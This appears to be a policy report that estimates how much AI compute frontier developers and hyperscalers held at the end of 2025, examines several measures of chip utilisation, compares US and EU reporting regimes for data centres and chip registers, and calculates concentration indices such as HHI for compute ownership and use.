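A rough calculation shows how much the first two could explain. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024. If both companies' fleets grew at steady rates during 2025, Anthropic averaged about 560,000 H100e over the year and OpenAI about 900,000. Anthropic would then have paid about $1.38 per H100e-hour, a third less than OpenAI's $2.07. That discount is plausible for a customer that relies heavily on Trainium and TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs its owner 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar speed. The power and spending figures could therefore both be right, although the 2024 estimate comes from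 spending and an assumed price.

The Project Rainier data centres provide a check that doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo. Epoch AI attributes 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at the Indiana and Mississippi sites to Anthropic, which also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. A total of about a million is therefore plausible.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

When an AI developer is part of a larger company, researchers know roughly how many chips the parent owns but not how it divides them. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of them were running. Google's chief financial officer said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. Not all of that half is for outside customers, because Google Cloud also sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models. The other half supports DeepMind's research and consumer products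 as well as search, adverts, maps and translation.

Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) = about 1.6 million H100e

Both percentages are largely guesses. One clue is the "Alphabet-level activities" expense line in Google's accounts, which came to almost $17 billion in 2025 and consisted mainly of shared AI research, but also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. If Google spent half of this on compute at its low internal cost, DeepMind would have had roughly a million H100e for research alone. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute, which would leave very little of the internal half for everything else. Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind is therefore wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e.

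Besides frontier AI, Meta uses its AI chips mainly for the recommender systems that choose posts and adverts. The company said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommenders but also things unrelated to AI. That statement is compatible with a large share for its frontier division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. For example, if AI took 70% of capital spending and generative AI took 49%, the core business would still get 51%, but recommenders would get only 21%, or 30% of the AI spending. Industry analysts put the frontier division's share at roughly half, and Epoch AI uses a range of 33% to 80%, which it describes as "vibe-sy".

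Meta had also begun to rent chips by the end of 2025, but probably not many. It had signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave. But in the first quarter of 2026, only two customers each accounted for more than 10% of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the contract's eventual rate.

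| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Meaning of the power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Reliance on a rival's estimate |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Share of Meta's chips |
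| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Opening date of part of Colossus 2 |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure of 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The higher estimate includes a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's second phase was already running. OpenAI and DeepMind were too close to rank, but Anthropic was almost certainly behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

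### When a cloud company runs the model

Microsoft has sold access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud and chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do the same with Anthropic's Claude. Either the developer or the cloud company could count as the user of these chips, and Epoch AI decides based on how each developer accounts for the sales. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and didn't pay for the compute, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total. Anthropic pays for the compute and records all of the revenue, so Epoch AI includes the chips in Anthropic's total.

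This makes the two companies' compute look closer than it would under a single rule. The chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models may have amounted to as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, while cloud companies' sales of Claude took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. Excluding the compute used to serve models through cloud companies raises the ratio to 1.6, and including it for both raises the ratio to as much as 1.8.

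The best rule depends on the question. A developer may be unable to move these chips to research, so they add little to its ability to train a new model. But they matter when measuring how much of the world's compute runs its models. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from these sales, which weakens the case for crediting the chips to OpenAI.

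### Contracts signed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded quickly since those estimates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would come to $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend $6 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of the previous year. Its new capacity included Colossus 1.

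In May Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If OpenAI used B200s for all of its growth, that would give it about 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. There is no year-end disclosure yet to test this estimate, and the assumption that all the growth uses B200s is becoming less safe. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported that OpenAI had contracted for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years.

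The largest headline figures describe future plans. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a site with more than five times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but a leased campus doesn't necessarily have chips. Plans also change quickly. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI told investors in February that its compute spending target was $600 billion, and a July presentation gave $856 billion.

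Even the price in a signed contract can give a misleading estimate of the number of chips. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. Epoch AI takes these to be Blackwells, equal to about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Someone who knew only the monthly payment and assumed OpenAI's implied 2025 price of $1.70 would have estimated 740,000 H100e. It isn't clear that Google has the chips yet, since Epoch AI did not list Google among the users of Colossus 2 in late November.

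SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. After SpaceX rented out Colossus 1, roughly 1.1 million of these remained for SpaceXAI. The deals with Google and the developer Reflection reduce SpaceXAI's share, while new construction adds to SpaceX's total.

### Four kinds of utilisation

These estimates still describe capacity, and some of it does no work. "Utilisation" can refer to at least four ratios:

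operational share = chips running ÷ chips sold

rental rate = chips under contract ÷ chips offered for rent

busy share = time spent working ÷ time available

model FLOP utilisation (MFU) = operations the model requires ÷ operations possible at peak speed

A chip can score high on one measure of use and low on another. For example, a GPU that a company rents but leaves idle raises the share of chips that are rented and lowers the share that are busy.

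### Chips waiting for power

Most of the evidence on the operational share, the fraction of sold chips that are running, comes from company accounts. These show when sellers book revenue and sometimes when cloud companies start earning revenue from the chips. Roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts 16 million of them (80%) as running if installation takes one quarter, since that many had been sold by the end of September, and 12 million (60%) if it takes two. The difference of 4 million H100e is more than twice OpenAI's fleet.

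Fast growth makes the share low even when nobody is hoarding chips. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and installation takes *L* years:

operational share = 1 ÷ g^L

A three-month delay gives 76% if the stock triples each year, and 90% if it grows by 50% each year.

Assuming the same delay for every chip can also mislead. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start running immediately. If sales had tripled the stock to 20 million in that year, about 11 million would be running. Applying a one-year delay to every chip would give fewer than 7 million.

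Delays vary between companies and over time. In 2025 CoreWeave was speeding up its installations, while overheating racks delayed many GB200s elsewhere for months. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a shareholder letter that the company typically spends cash 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers. That range includes land and buildings, so the delay for chips alone should be near the lower end or below it.

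Power shortages may have lengthened the wait at Amazon in 2026. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) relays a Business Insider report on internal emails. According to the emails, Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and $3 billion a month after that. Some of these went to warehouses because the data centres lacked the power to run them. Amazon called storing finished racks "best business practice". We can't calculate a new operational share from the emails because they don't establish how many racks were waiting, but they show why a delay measured in 2025 may be too short for 2026. Amazon had also started taking ownership of racks before they reached a data centre, which lengthens the gap between ownership and use even if installation is no slower.

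### Rented, busy and fast

Cloud companies rarely publish the share of their chip capacity that customers rent, but it can be roughly estimated from revenue. At the prices in Epoch AI's revenue check on CoreWeave, the company's fleet would have earned about $6.2 billion in 2025 if customers had rented every chip all the time. It actually earned $5.1 billion, which implies that customers rented 83% of capacity. If the true prices were 10% higher, the share would be 75%.

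Rising rental prices suggest that few powered chips lack a customer. Renting a B200 at short notice cost $6.01 an hour in October 2026, up from a low of $4.29 in January, according to an index in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”,数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* (龙), a Chinese report on Amazon's warehouses. Prices can't show whether customers use the chips they rent, because in a shortage a company may keep idle chips for fear of not getting them back.

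Monitoring software directly measures the share of time a chip is busy. Power draw is a rougher guide, because a chip uses much less electricity when idle. In large training runs, most of the lost time comes from faults. Meta's 2024 technical report on its Llama 3 models put effective training time at more than 90%. Cawley (2026), in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, reported Nvidia's claim that as little as 60% of a data centre's power goes to actual AI work, with failures and restarts taking 10%. Cooling and power conversion also use electricity, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much of the time chips are busy.

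A busy chip may still do far less arithmetic than it could. Common monitoring tools count a GPU as active whenever any program is running on it, even if most of its circuits are waiting for data. Such waiting is especially common in inference, because a chip generating text one piece at a time has to keep fetching the model from memory. *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026), a press release about a study by the firm NAND Research, also states that how busy GPUs are doesn't accurately measure their productive output.

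Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) avoids this problem. Researchers calculate how many operations a model needs from its size and the amount of text it processes, then divide by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. Most of the evidence comes from developers' technical reports, which have become less informative as companies disclose less. Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, trained on up to 16,000 H100s. Newer frontier models may have a higher or lower MFU.

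Meta's percentages are for 16-bit arithmetic, while H100e is based on the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high on an H100. An MFU of 40% at 16 bits is therefore 20% of the 8-bit peak.

### From chips sold to useful work

Multiplying the ratios gives a rough idea of how much work a million H100s might do soon after they are sold. This example uses a one-quarter installation delay, CoreWeave's implied rental rate, and Meta's figures for training.

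| Stage | Ratio | H100e remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | | 1,000,000 |
| Running | 80% | 800,000 |
| Rented | 83% | 664,000 |
| Busy | 90% | 598,000 |
| Useful arithmetic | 20% of 8-bit peak | 120,000 |

About 12% of the theoretical capacity does useful arithmetic. This amounts to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations a day, twice the training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. The other 88% is not all waste, because more than half of the loss in the last step comes from the choice of 16-bit numbers, and no real program reaches a chip's peak speed for long.

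The ratios come from different companies and years, so 12% isn't an estimate for the world. The busy share could change the result most. If it were 5% instead of 90%, only about 6,600 H100e of useful work would remain. Researchers also have to avoid applying a ratio twice. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e are already running and rented, so the calculation for OpenAI would start with the busy share.

### Do most companies' GPUs sit idle?

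*Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion piece, makes a popular claim that implies a busy share of 5%. The number matches a finding published two months earlier by Cast AI (2026), which sells software for cutting cloud costs. It found that GPU utilisation averaged 5% in clusters running Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines. The sample was 23,000 clusters, according to Knowles (2026) in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*.

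The data are better than a guess, since they come from direct measurements in Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds in 2025 and early 2026. But they don't support the headline, because an average of 5% could mean that every GPU is busy for a twentieth of the time, rather than that 95% of GPUs do nothing. The clusters were in public clouds, so the companies using them were mostly renting the GPUs from hyperscalers.

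The sample is also unlikely to be typical. Cast AI measured organisations before they switched on its automation features, and companies with a lot of waste have the most reason to try such a product. Cast AI describes the 5% both as an average across clusters and as a fleet-wide average, but doesn't explain how it weighted large and small clusters, which could make a large difference. If 19 clusters of eight GPUs each ran at 3% and one cluster of 10,000 ran at 50%, the average across clusters would be about 5%, but the average across GPUs would be about 49%. Cast AI did find a cluster of 136 H200s running at 49%.

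The report also uses "utilisation" inconsistently. In an example of several programs sharing GPUs, utilisation rises from about 100% to between 200% and 300%. A chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, so the figure must measure something else, probably how much capacity the programs had requested.

Surveys give some independent support for the broader claim. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of companies running AI in production said in September 2026 that the GPUs they used were idle at least half the time. The whole survey had only 102 respondents, but 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), a Chinese analysis, reports that results stayed between 77% and 81% over three consecutive months, with 385 respondents in all. The analysis suggests that many companies bought GPUs because they feared a shortage, but their staff then preferred models from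 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also notes that some of the idle capacity may be a deliberate reserve for busy periods.

These are people's own estimates, and each company counts once no matter how many GPUs it has. Firms that sell a remedy for idle capacity also commonly complain about it. *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* (Stevens, 2026) quotes an executive at ScaleOps, another seller of software for managing cloud resources, as saying that paid-for capacity sits idle despite the shortage.

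Many ordinary companies therefore probably leave their GPUs idle much of the time, but 5% is too uncertain to use as an average even for them. Neither source measures the fleets of frontier developers or the chips that hyperscalers use for their own products, which together make up most of the world's compute. If those larger users keep their chips busier, the work done on AI chips is more concentrated than the chips themselves.

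## What official reporting could add to outside estimates

Companies that run AI chips monitor how heavily the chips are used, so their records already contain much of what outsiders have to estimate. Governments could require companies to report this information. The EU and the United States have begun to collect information about data centres, but it mostly covers electricity and water, and none of their rules or proposals so far clearly requires a count of AI chips.

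### What outsiders can't see

The names of a data centre's tenants and their shares of its chips are often secret. Epoch AI could name four users of Colossus 2 but not their shares. Cloud companies know both, and requiring them to list each large customer with the number and type of chips it rents would provide the missing information.

How a company allocates chips internally is harder to report. Epoch AI had to guess how much of Google's compute DeepMind uses. Google could report chip-hours by purpose, but a regulator would first have to define the purposes. For example, Google's search engine now gives answers written by its Gemini models, and two accountants could reasonably classify the chips that produce them differently. The regulator would also have to define utilisation, perhaps as the share of hours in which rented chips were working, because otherwise a company could choose whichever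 ratio looked best.

Transfers between owners need a different reporting requirement. A yearly count can show that chips are missing, as Nvidia's count at Megaspeed reportedly did, but not where they went. If the seller and the buyer both had to report every large sale, a sale reported by only one of them would stand out within weeks.

### The American cluster rule

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to creating a register of compute. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. In January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies developing the most capable models. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024).

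The rule covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and connections faster than 300 gigabits per second between machines. At the H100's 8-bit peak, the threshold works out as:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = about 50,500 H100s

The proposal didn't specify 8-bit operations, and at 16 bits it would take about twice as many H100s to reach the threshold. At the time, the department thought at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters and models. Colossus 1 alone now has more than five times the 8-bit threshold.

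American companies above the threshold, or expecting to cross it within six months, would have notified the department every quarter and then had 30 days to answer its questions. The rule required questions about training plans, security, safety tests, and who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It did not require questions about chip counts, or even about the location and computing power that the order had called for, although the department could have added them. The answers would have been confidential under the Defense Production Act, so the public would have learned nothing about individual companies.

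President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. A separate proposal, also unfinished, would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained certain large AI models. That would have identified some tenants, but it could not have shown how much compute Anthropic rents from Amazon, because both are American.

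### Europe's energy database

The EU has a reporting duty in force, though its purpose is energy efficiency. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report once a year. That is enough power for about 340 H100s and their supporting equipment, so the threshold is roughly 1/150 of the one in the American rule. Each report includes the site's owner, operator, municipality, opening date, IT power, and energy and water use.

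Two of these figures give some indication of utilisation. The average load is the energy that the IT equipment used in a year, as a share of what it would have used at full installed power for all 8,760 hours. A site with 100 megawatts of IT equipment that used 613 gigawatt-hours ran at an average of 70% of its installed power. The chips may have been busy for a smaller share of the time, because idle chips also draw some power.

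The report also includes a figure for server capacity, but as a benchmark score rather than a chip count. Operators may look up the score by the part number of a server's ordinary processor, so a server with eight AI chips could get the same score as one with none.

The report also omits tenants' names. In a colocation data centre, customers install their own servers in rented space, and the operator may gather their figures through an anonymous system. The report names the data centre's owner, who may own none of the chips.

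The European Commission sees the report for each site, and each member state sees the reports from its own territory. The public sees only totals and averages, which the Commission publishes on an online dashboard. The top size class starts at 10 megawatts, so it groups an ordinary 12-megawatt data centre with the largest AI campuses.

Some information about individual sites should become public soon. The European Commission proposed a rating scheme for data centres on 21 September, described in its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), and the first labels are due in 2027. The labels will rate efficiency, not computing capacity. The law firm Philip Lee notes that the March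 draft exempts data centres used solely for defence and civil protection, which would leave a gap in any count of state-controlled compute. According to another law firm, Linklaters, a later review may consider performance indicators for IT equipment and audits of the reported data. That review would be a natural time to add AI chips.

### American power surveys

In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, launched three voluntary pilot studies of data centres, with questions about servers as well as energy. EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) urged the agency to make an annual survey mandatory, and the Department of Energy (2026) replied that it planned a mandatory survey after the pilots.

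EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover data centres with at least one megawatt of IT capacity and have about 1,400 respondents. EIA would publish only aggregate statistics. Its notice doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer. Commenters could still propose a question about AI chips before the comment period closes on 26 January 2027. Answering it would add little work for operators, who presumably know which chips they have.

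商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on the legal site JD Supra, describes two other American measures. It says that Congress passed a bill on 1 December telling EIA to add computing sites to an existing electricity form, though the bill would then need the president's signature. The other measure, which federal energy regulators have approved, requires utilities to report to a registry of large loads any customer that uses 50 megawatts or more.

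That registry could cover many of the sites that the abandoned cluster rule was meant to find. At a PUE of 1.2, a 50-megawatt data centre has about 42 megawatts of IT power. Filled with B200s, it would have about 50,000 H100e, almost exactly the 2024 threshold. But a registry of electricity customers wouldn't show whether a site held B200s, older chips or ordinary servers.

| | US cluster rule | EU database | US survey (EIA-872) |
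|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁰ operations per second | 500 kilowatts of IT power | 1 megawatt of IT capacity |
| AI chip counts | Not specified | No | Not yet known |
| Tenants' names | Not specified | No | Not yet known |
| What the public sees | Nothing on individual companies | Totals, plus site ratings from 2027 | Totals |
| Status | Proposed 2024, order revoked 2025 | In force | Proposed November 2026 |

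### Following chips by serial number

A register of chips would need a way to identify each one. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already have serial numbers, which makers use for warranties and repairs. The designer could file each number with the first buyer's name, and later owners could report any sale, as people do with cars. The register would also need to record scrapped and broken chips, or it would gradually overstate how many still work.

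Paper records can be false, so some proposals add a location check. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond:

greatest possible distance = 300 kilometres × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

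A chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That rules out Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, but not Malaysia, just across the border. A slow reply proves very little, since a busy network can also cause delays. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and replies from another machine. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, which can change without the chip moving, as could have happened when Anthropic took over Colossus 1.

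The parts of such a system exist, but no country has combined them into a working public register. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets operators monitor their GPUs, including their location. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips for export.

On-site inspection is the oldest method, and it can work without looking at every chip. If inspectors pick chips at random from the register and ask to see them, the probability of finding at least one missing is:

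1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

If a tenth of the chips are missing, inspectors who check 30 have a 96% chance of noticing. If only one in a hundred is missing, they need to check about 300 for a similar chance. They would also have to query each chip directly instead of reading its label, to guard against tricks like the dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case.

Companies and governments have several objections to these measures. A list of every large group of AI chips would be useful to thieves and saboteurs. Software that reports a chip's location gives hackers another target, and buyers may fear that it could also switch the chip off. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. Customer lists raise privacy concerns, and a developer's rivals could learn a lot about its plans from how much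 compute it rents and when.

Disclosing locations is least worrying for the largest sites, since anyone can already find many of them in satellite images. Information about who the tenants are and how capacity is allocated is far more sensitive. A regulator could keep that information confidential and publish only the combined share of the five largest holders. But with so few companies in the market, each of the five could subtract its own share and learn something about the others.

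### A sample entry

A workable entry would list the owner, operator, users and creditors separately. The table shows an example for Larkfield, an invented data centre. Marlow Leasing owns its chips, Tarn Cloud operates them, Pell AI and Osier Search rent them, and Harrow Bank has lent money against them.

| Field | Entry for 30 September 2026 | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates of the building | Satellite images |
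| Chip owner | Marlow Leasing (no parent company) | Sellers' records |
| Operator | Tarn Cloud | Electricity contract |
| Chips held | 40,000 B200s and 10,000 H100s, with serial numbers | Inspection of a random sample |
| Chips running | 36,000 B200s and 10,000 H100s | Electricity meter |
| Peak capacity | 110,000 H100e held, 100,000 running | Calculation from chip counts |
| IT power of running chips | 90 megawatts | Cooling equipment |
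| First tenant | Pell AI: 24,000 B200s until December 2028, 90 days' notice | Pell AI's filing |
| Second tenant | Osier Search: 8,000 B200s and 10,000 H100s until June 2027, no early exit | Osier Search's filing |
| Running but not rented | 4,000 B200s | Operator's revenue |
| Busy share, last quarter | Pell AI 85%, Osier Search 60% | Electricity use |
| Lender's claim | Harrow Bank: $1.2 billion, secured on the B200s | Loan documents |
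| Transfers, last quarter | 2,000 H100s sold on 14 August, with serial numbers and buyer | Buyer's filing |

The capacity figures count each B200 as 2.5 H100e. Marlow therefore holds 110,000 H100e, but chips worth 10,000 of that are still in boxes. Pell AI can use 60,000 and Osier Search 30,000, which leaves 10,000 running without a customer. A table of owners would list all 110,000 under Marlow, a leasing company that may have no control over what the chips compute.

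A contract's notice period matters as much as its end date. Pell AI's contract looks longer than Osier Search's, but Tarn Cloud could end it with three months' notice. The entry doesn't show whether Pell AI uses its chips to train models or to run finished ones. Only Pell AI could report that, and its statement would be one of the hardest for outsiders to verify.

### How a register could mislead

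The choice of reporting threshold can badly distort measured market shares. Suppose a country has a million H100e. One company holds 600,000 of them at six equal sites, and 40 small companies hold 10,000 each. If only sites above 50,000 H100e have to report, the register will list only the large company, and its share will appear to be 100% instead of 60%. If that company instead spread its chips across 15 sites of 40,000 each, the register would be empty.

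Applying the threshold to a company's total holdings would solve the second problem but not the first. To solve the first, the regulator could divide the large company's 600,000 by an outside estimate of the country's total, based on sales, instead of by the sum of the filings.

Companies can also fall below a threshold by splitting their holdings. Marlow could place its chips in three subsidiaries with 45,000, 40,000 and 25,000 H100e, perhaps only to satisfy lenders, who often want collateral in a separate company. None of the three would reach a threshold of 50,000, so filings need to name the ultimate parent. Joint ventures need a rule for dividing chips among the partners. The same chips could also be counted twice. If Marlow and Tarn Cloud both reported Larkfield's 110,000 H100e, the total would include 220,000 unless someone matched the serial numbers.

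Late filing matters more than it would in a slower-growing industry. The world's computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, or 27% a quarter. If two companies of equal size grow at that rate and one files three-month-old figures, their shares of the combined total will appear to be 56% and 44%.

The EU's yearly reporting cycle would be much too slow for measuring AI compute. Operators report by 15 May on the previous calendar year. If a company's capacity grew at the world rate, its year-end figure would be only 70% of its true capacity by that deadline, and 27% just before the next year's filing. The EU's figure for installed power lags further because it is a weighted average over the year. For a site that doubled from 100 to 200 megawatts at the end of June, the operator would report 150.

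### Auditing the filings

Outside estimates would still be useful with a register in place, because companies make mistakes and may have reasons to lie. The best way to check the register's total is to compare it with sales. Chips sold should equal the increase in registered chips, plus those in transit, below the threshold, exported to countries outside the register, or scrapped. A gap much larger than the error in the sales estimate would suggest that some owners hadn't filed.

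Estimates of parts supply could also help check the filings, as they do for sales estimates. If designers reported selling more chips than the memory and packaging estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* allow, either the filings or the estimates would be wrong. But parts estimates can't show which owner has a missing chip.

Checks on single sites are less precise. If Tarn Cloud claimed to be running 50,000 B200s at Larkfield instead of 36,000, the site would need 119 megawatts of IT power instead of 90. An analyst measuring the cooling equipment could easily miss the difference, which is within the normal error of such estimates. An electricity meter would show the difference if the chips were busy, so the power surveys governments are now planning could help audit a chip register even if they include no questions about chips.

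The register would also help analysts, because quarterly filings could quickly correct errors such as Epoch AI's overcount of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. But once researchers adjusted their models to match the filings, agreement between the two would no longer show that the filings are right. To check the filings, someone would have to keep making estimates without using them.

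## Turning shares into a measure of concentration

A full account of the world's compute, whether from a register or from outside estimates, would be a long list of holders. Researchers reduce the list to one or two numbers to judge how concentrated the compute is, or whether concentration is rising. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on whose shares they count and what total they divide by.

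### Three measures

The five-firm share is the combined share of the five largest holders. It does not depend on how that total is divided among them. It is 70% if five companies hold 14% each, and also if one holds 66% and four hold 1% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) separates these cases by squaring each holder's percentage share before adding:

HHI = (first share)² + (second share)² + (third share)² + …

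If the other 30% belongs to many tiny holders, the first case gives 5 × 14² = 980 and the second gives 66² + 4 × 1² = 4,360. A single holder with a 100% share would give 100² = 10,000.

The effective number of holders is 10,000 divided by the HHI. It is the number of equally large holders that would produce the same HHI. It is about 10 in the first case and about 2.3 in the second.

### Owners

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for each of them. The table adds Epoch's estimates for CoreWeave and xAI and uses a world total of 20 million H100e. The figures for Microsoft ("just under 3.5 million") and Oracle ("just over 1 million") are approximate.

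| Owner | H100e (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.45 | 17.3% | 298 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.05 | 5.3% | 28 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Everyone else | 4.35 | 21.8% | 0 to 473 |

Nobody knows exactly how chips are divided within the last group, but two extreme cases set limits on the HHI. If the group consists of thousands of tiny holders, their squared shares add almost nothing, and the HHI is about 1,260. If it is a single company, the HHI is about 1,730. The effective number of owners is therefore between 5.8 and 7.9.

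The upper limit is unrealistic, because the group includes Chinese companies, European neoclouds and Tesla. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia compute. If no company in the group has more than CoreWeave, the HHI is highest when the group's chips are divided among five companies of CoreWeave's size, with a little left over. That adds only about 90 points, for a total of 1,350.

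Uncertainty about Google's holdings matters more. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. With all other holdings unchanged and the last group treated as tiny holders, the HHI would be about 1,170 at the bottom of that interval and 1,340 at the top.

### The merger threshold

According to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, American competition authorities treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500. Compute ownership is below both, even if all owners outside the seven named in the table are counted as one company. But if an analyst had figures only for the hyperscalers and counted everyone else, including CoreWeave and xAI, as one company, the HHI would be 2,060, which is above the current threshold. Whether the market is classified as highly concentrated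 can therefore depend on which small owners are listed separately.

The authorities use the index mainly to judge mergers. When two companies combine, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares. A merger of Google and Microsoft would add 2 × 25 × 17.25, or about 860 points, and take the HHI for compute ownership well past the threshold.

This threshold is meant for markets, where companies compete to sell similar things to the same customers, so it shouldn't be applied mechanically to a stock of chips. At the end of 2025, much of the world's compute wasn't for rent, including Meta's and about half of Google's, so a start-up that needs to rent a thousand GPUs has fewer potential suppliers than the table suggests. Even in a market, a high HHI doesn't prove that companies can overcharge. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can also rise because efficient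 companies win customers.

For a strategic asset, the absolute amount can matter more than the share. Oracle contributes only 28 points to the index, but it has a million H100e, which Epoch AI estimates would let a developer carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. Anyone worried about what a single company could do with its chips might prefer to count the owners above some fixed capacity. Five companies had at least a million H100e at the end of 2025. None did in early 2024, when the five hyperscalers had only about 1.6 million combined. The number of companies with very large fleets grew while the hyperscalers' combined share also grew.

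### Users, designers and countries

The conclusion about concentration changes completely when shares are calculated for something other than owners. The table uses the same two assumptions, treating unlisted holders first as many tiny holders and then as a single holder.

| What the shares measure | Largest holder | Five largest | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute owned, end of 2025 | Google, 25% | 71% | 1,260 to 1,730 | 7.9 to 5.8 |
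| Compute used, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 11% | 38% | 330 to 4,130 | 31 to 2.4 |
| Compute sold, by designer, late 2025 | Nvidia, 66% | 100% | 4,820 | 2.1 |
| Compute by country, since 2022 | United States, 72% | at least 82% | 5,280 to 5,610 | 1.9 to 1.8 |

The row for users takes the five frontier developers' estimated fleets as shares of 16 million H100e in operation. Its range is too wide to be useful because 62% of the compute is used by others, whose fleets have not been estimated. If none of them is larger than OpenAI, the upper limit falls to about 970, so use was probably less concentrated than ownership. If only 12 million H100e were running, the five developers' share would be 51% instead of 38%, and the lower limit would be 580.

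Counting only the five developers raises the HHI to about 2,200, above the merger threshold. That result means very little, since the HHI for five holders can't fall below 2,000 even with equal shares. The ranking also depends on how researchers define a user. OpenAI comes first when Google DeepMind counts as a separate organisation, but adding the chips Google uses for search, adverts and its other products gives Google about 2.3 million H100e, a third more than OpenAI.

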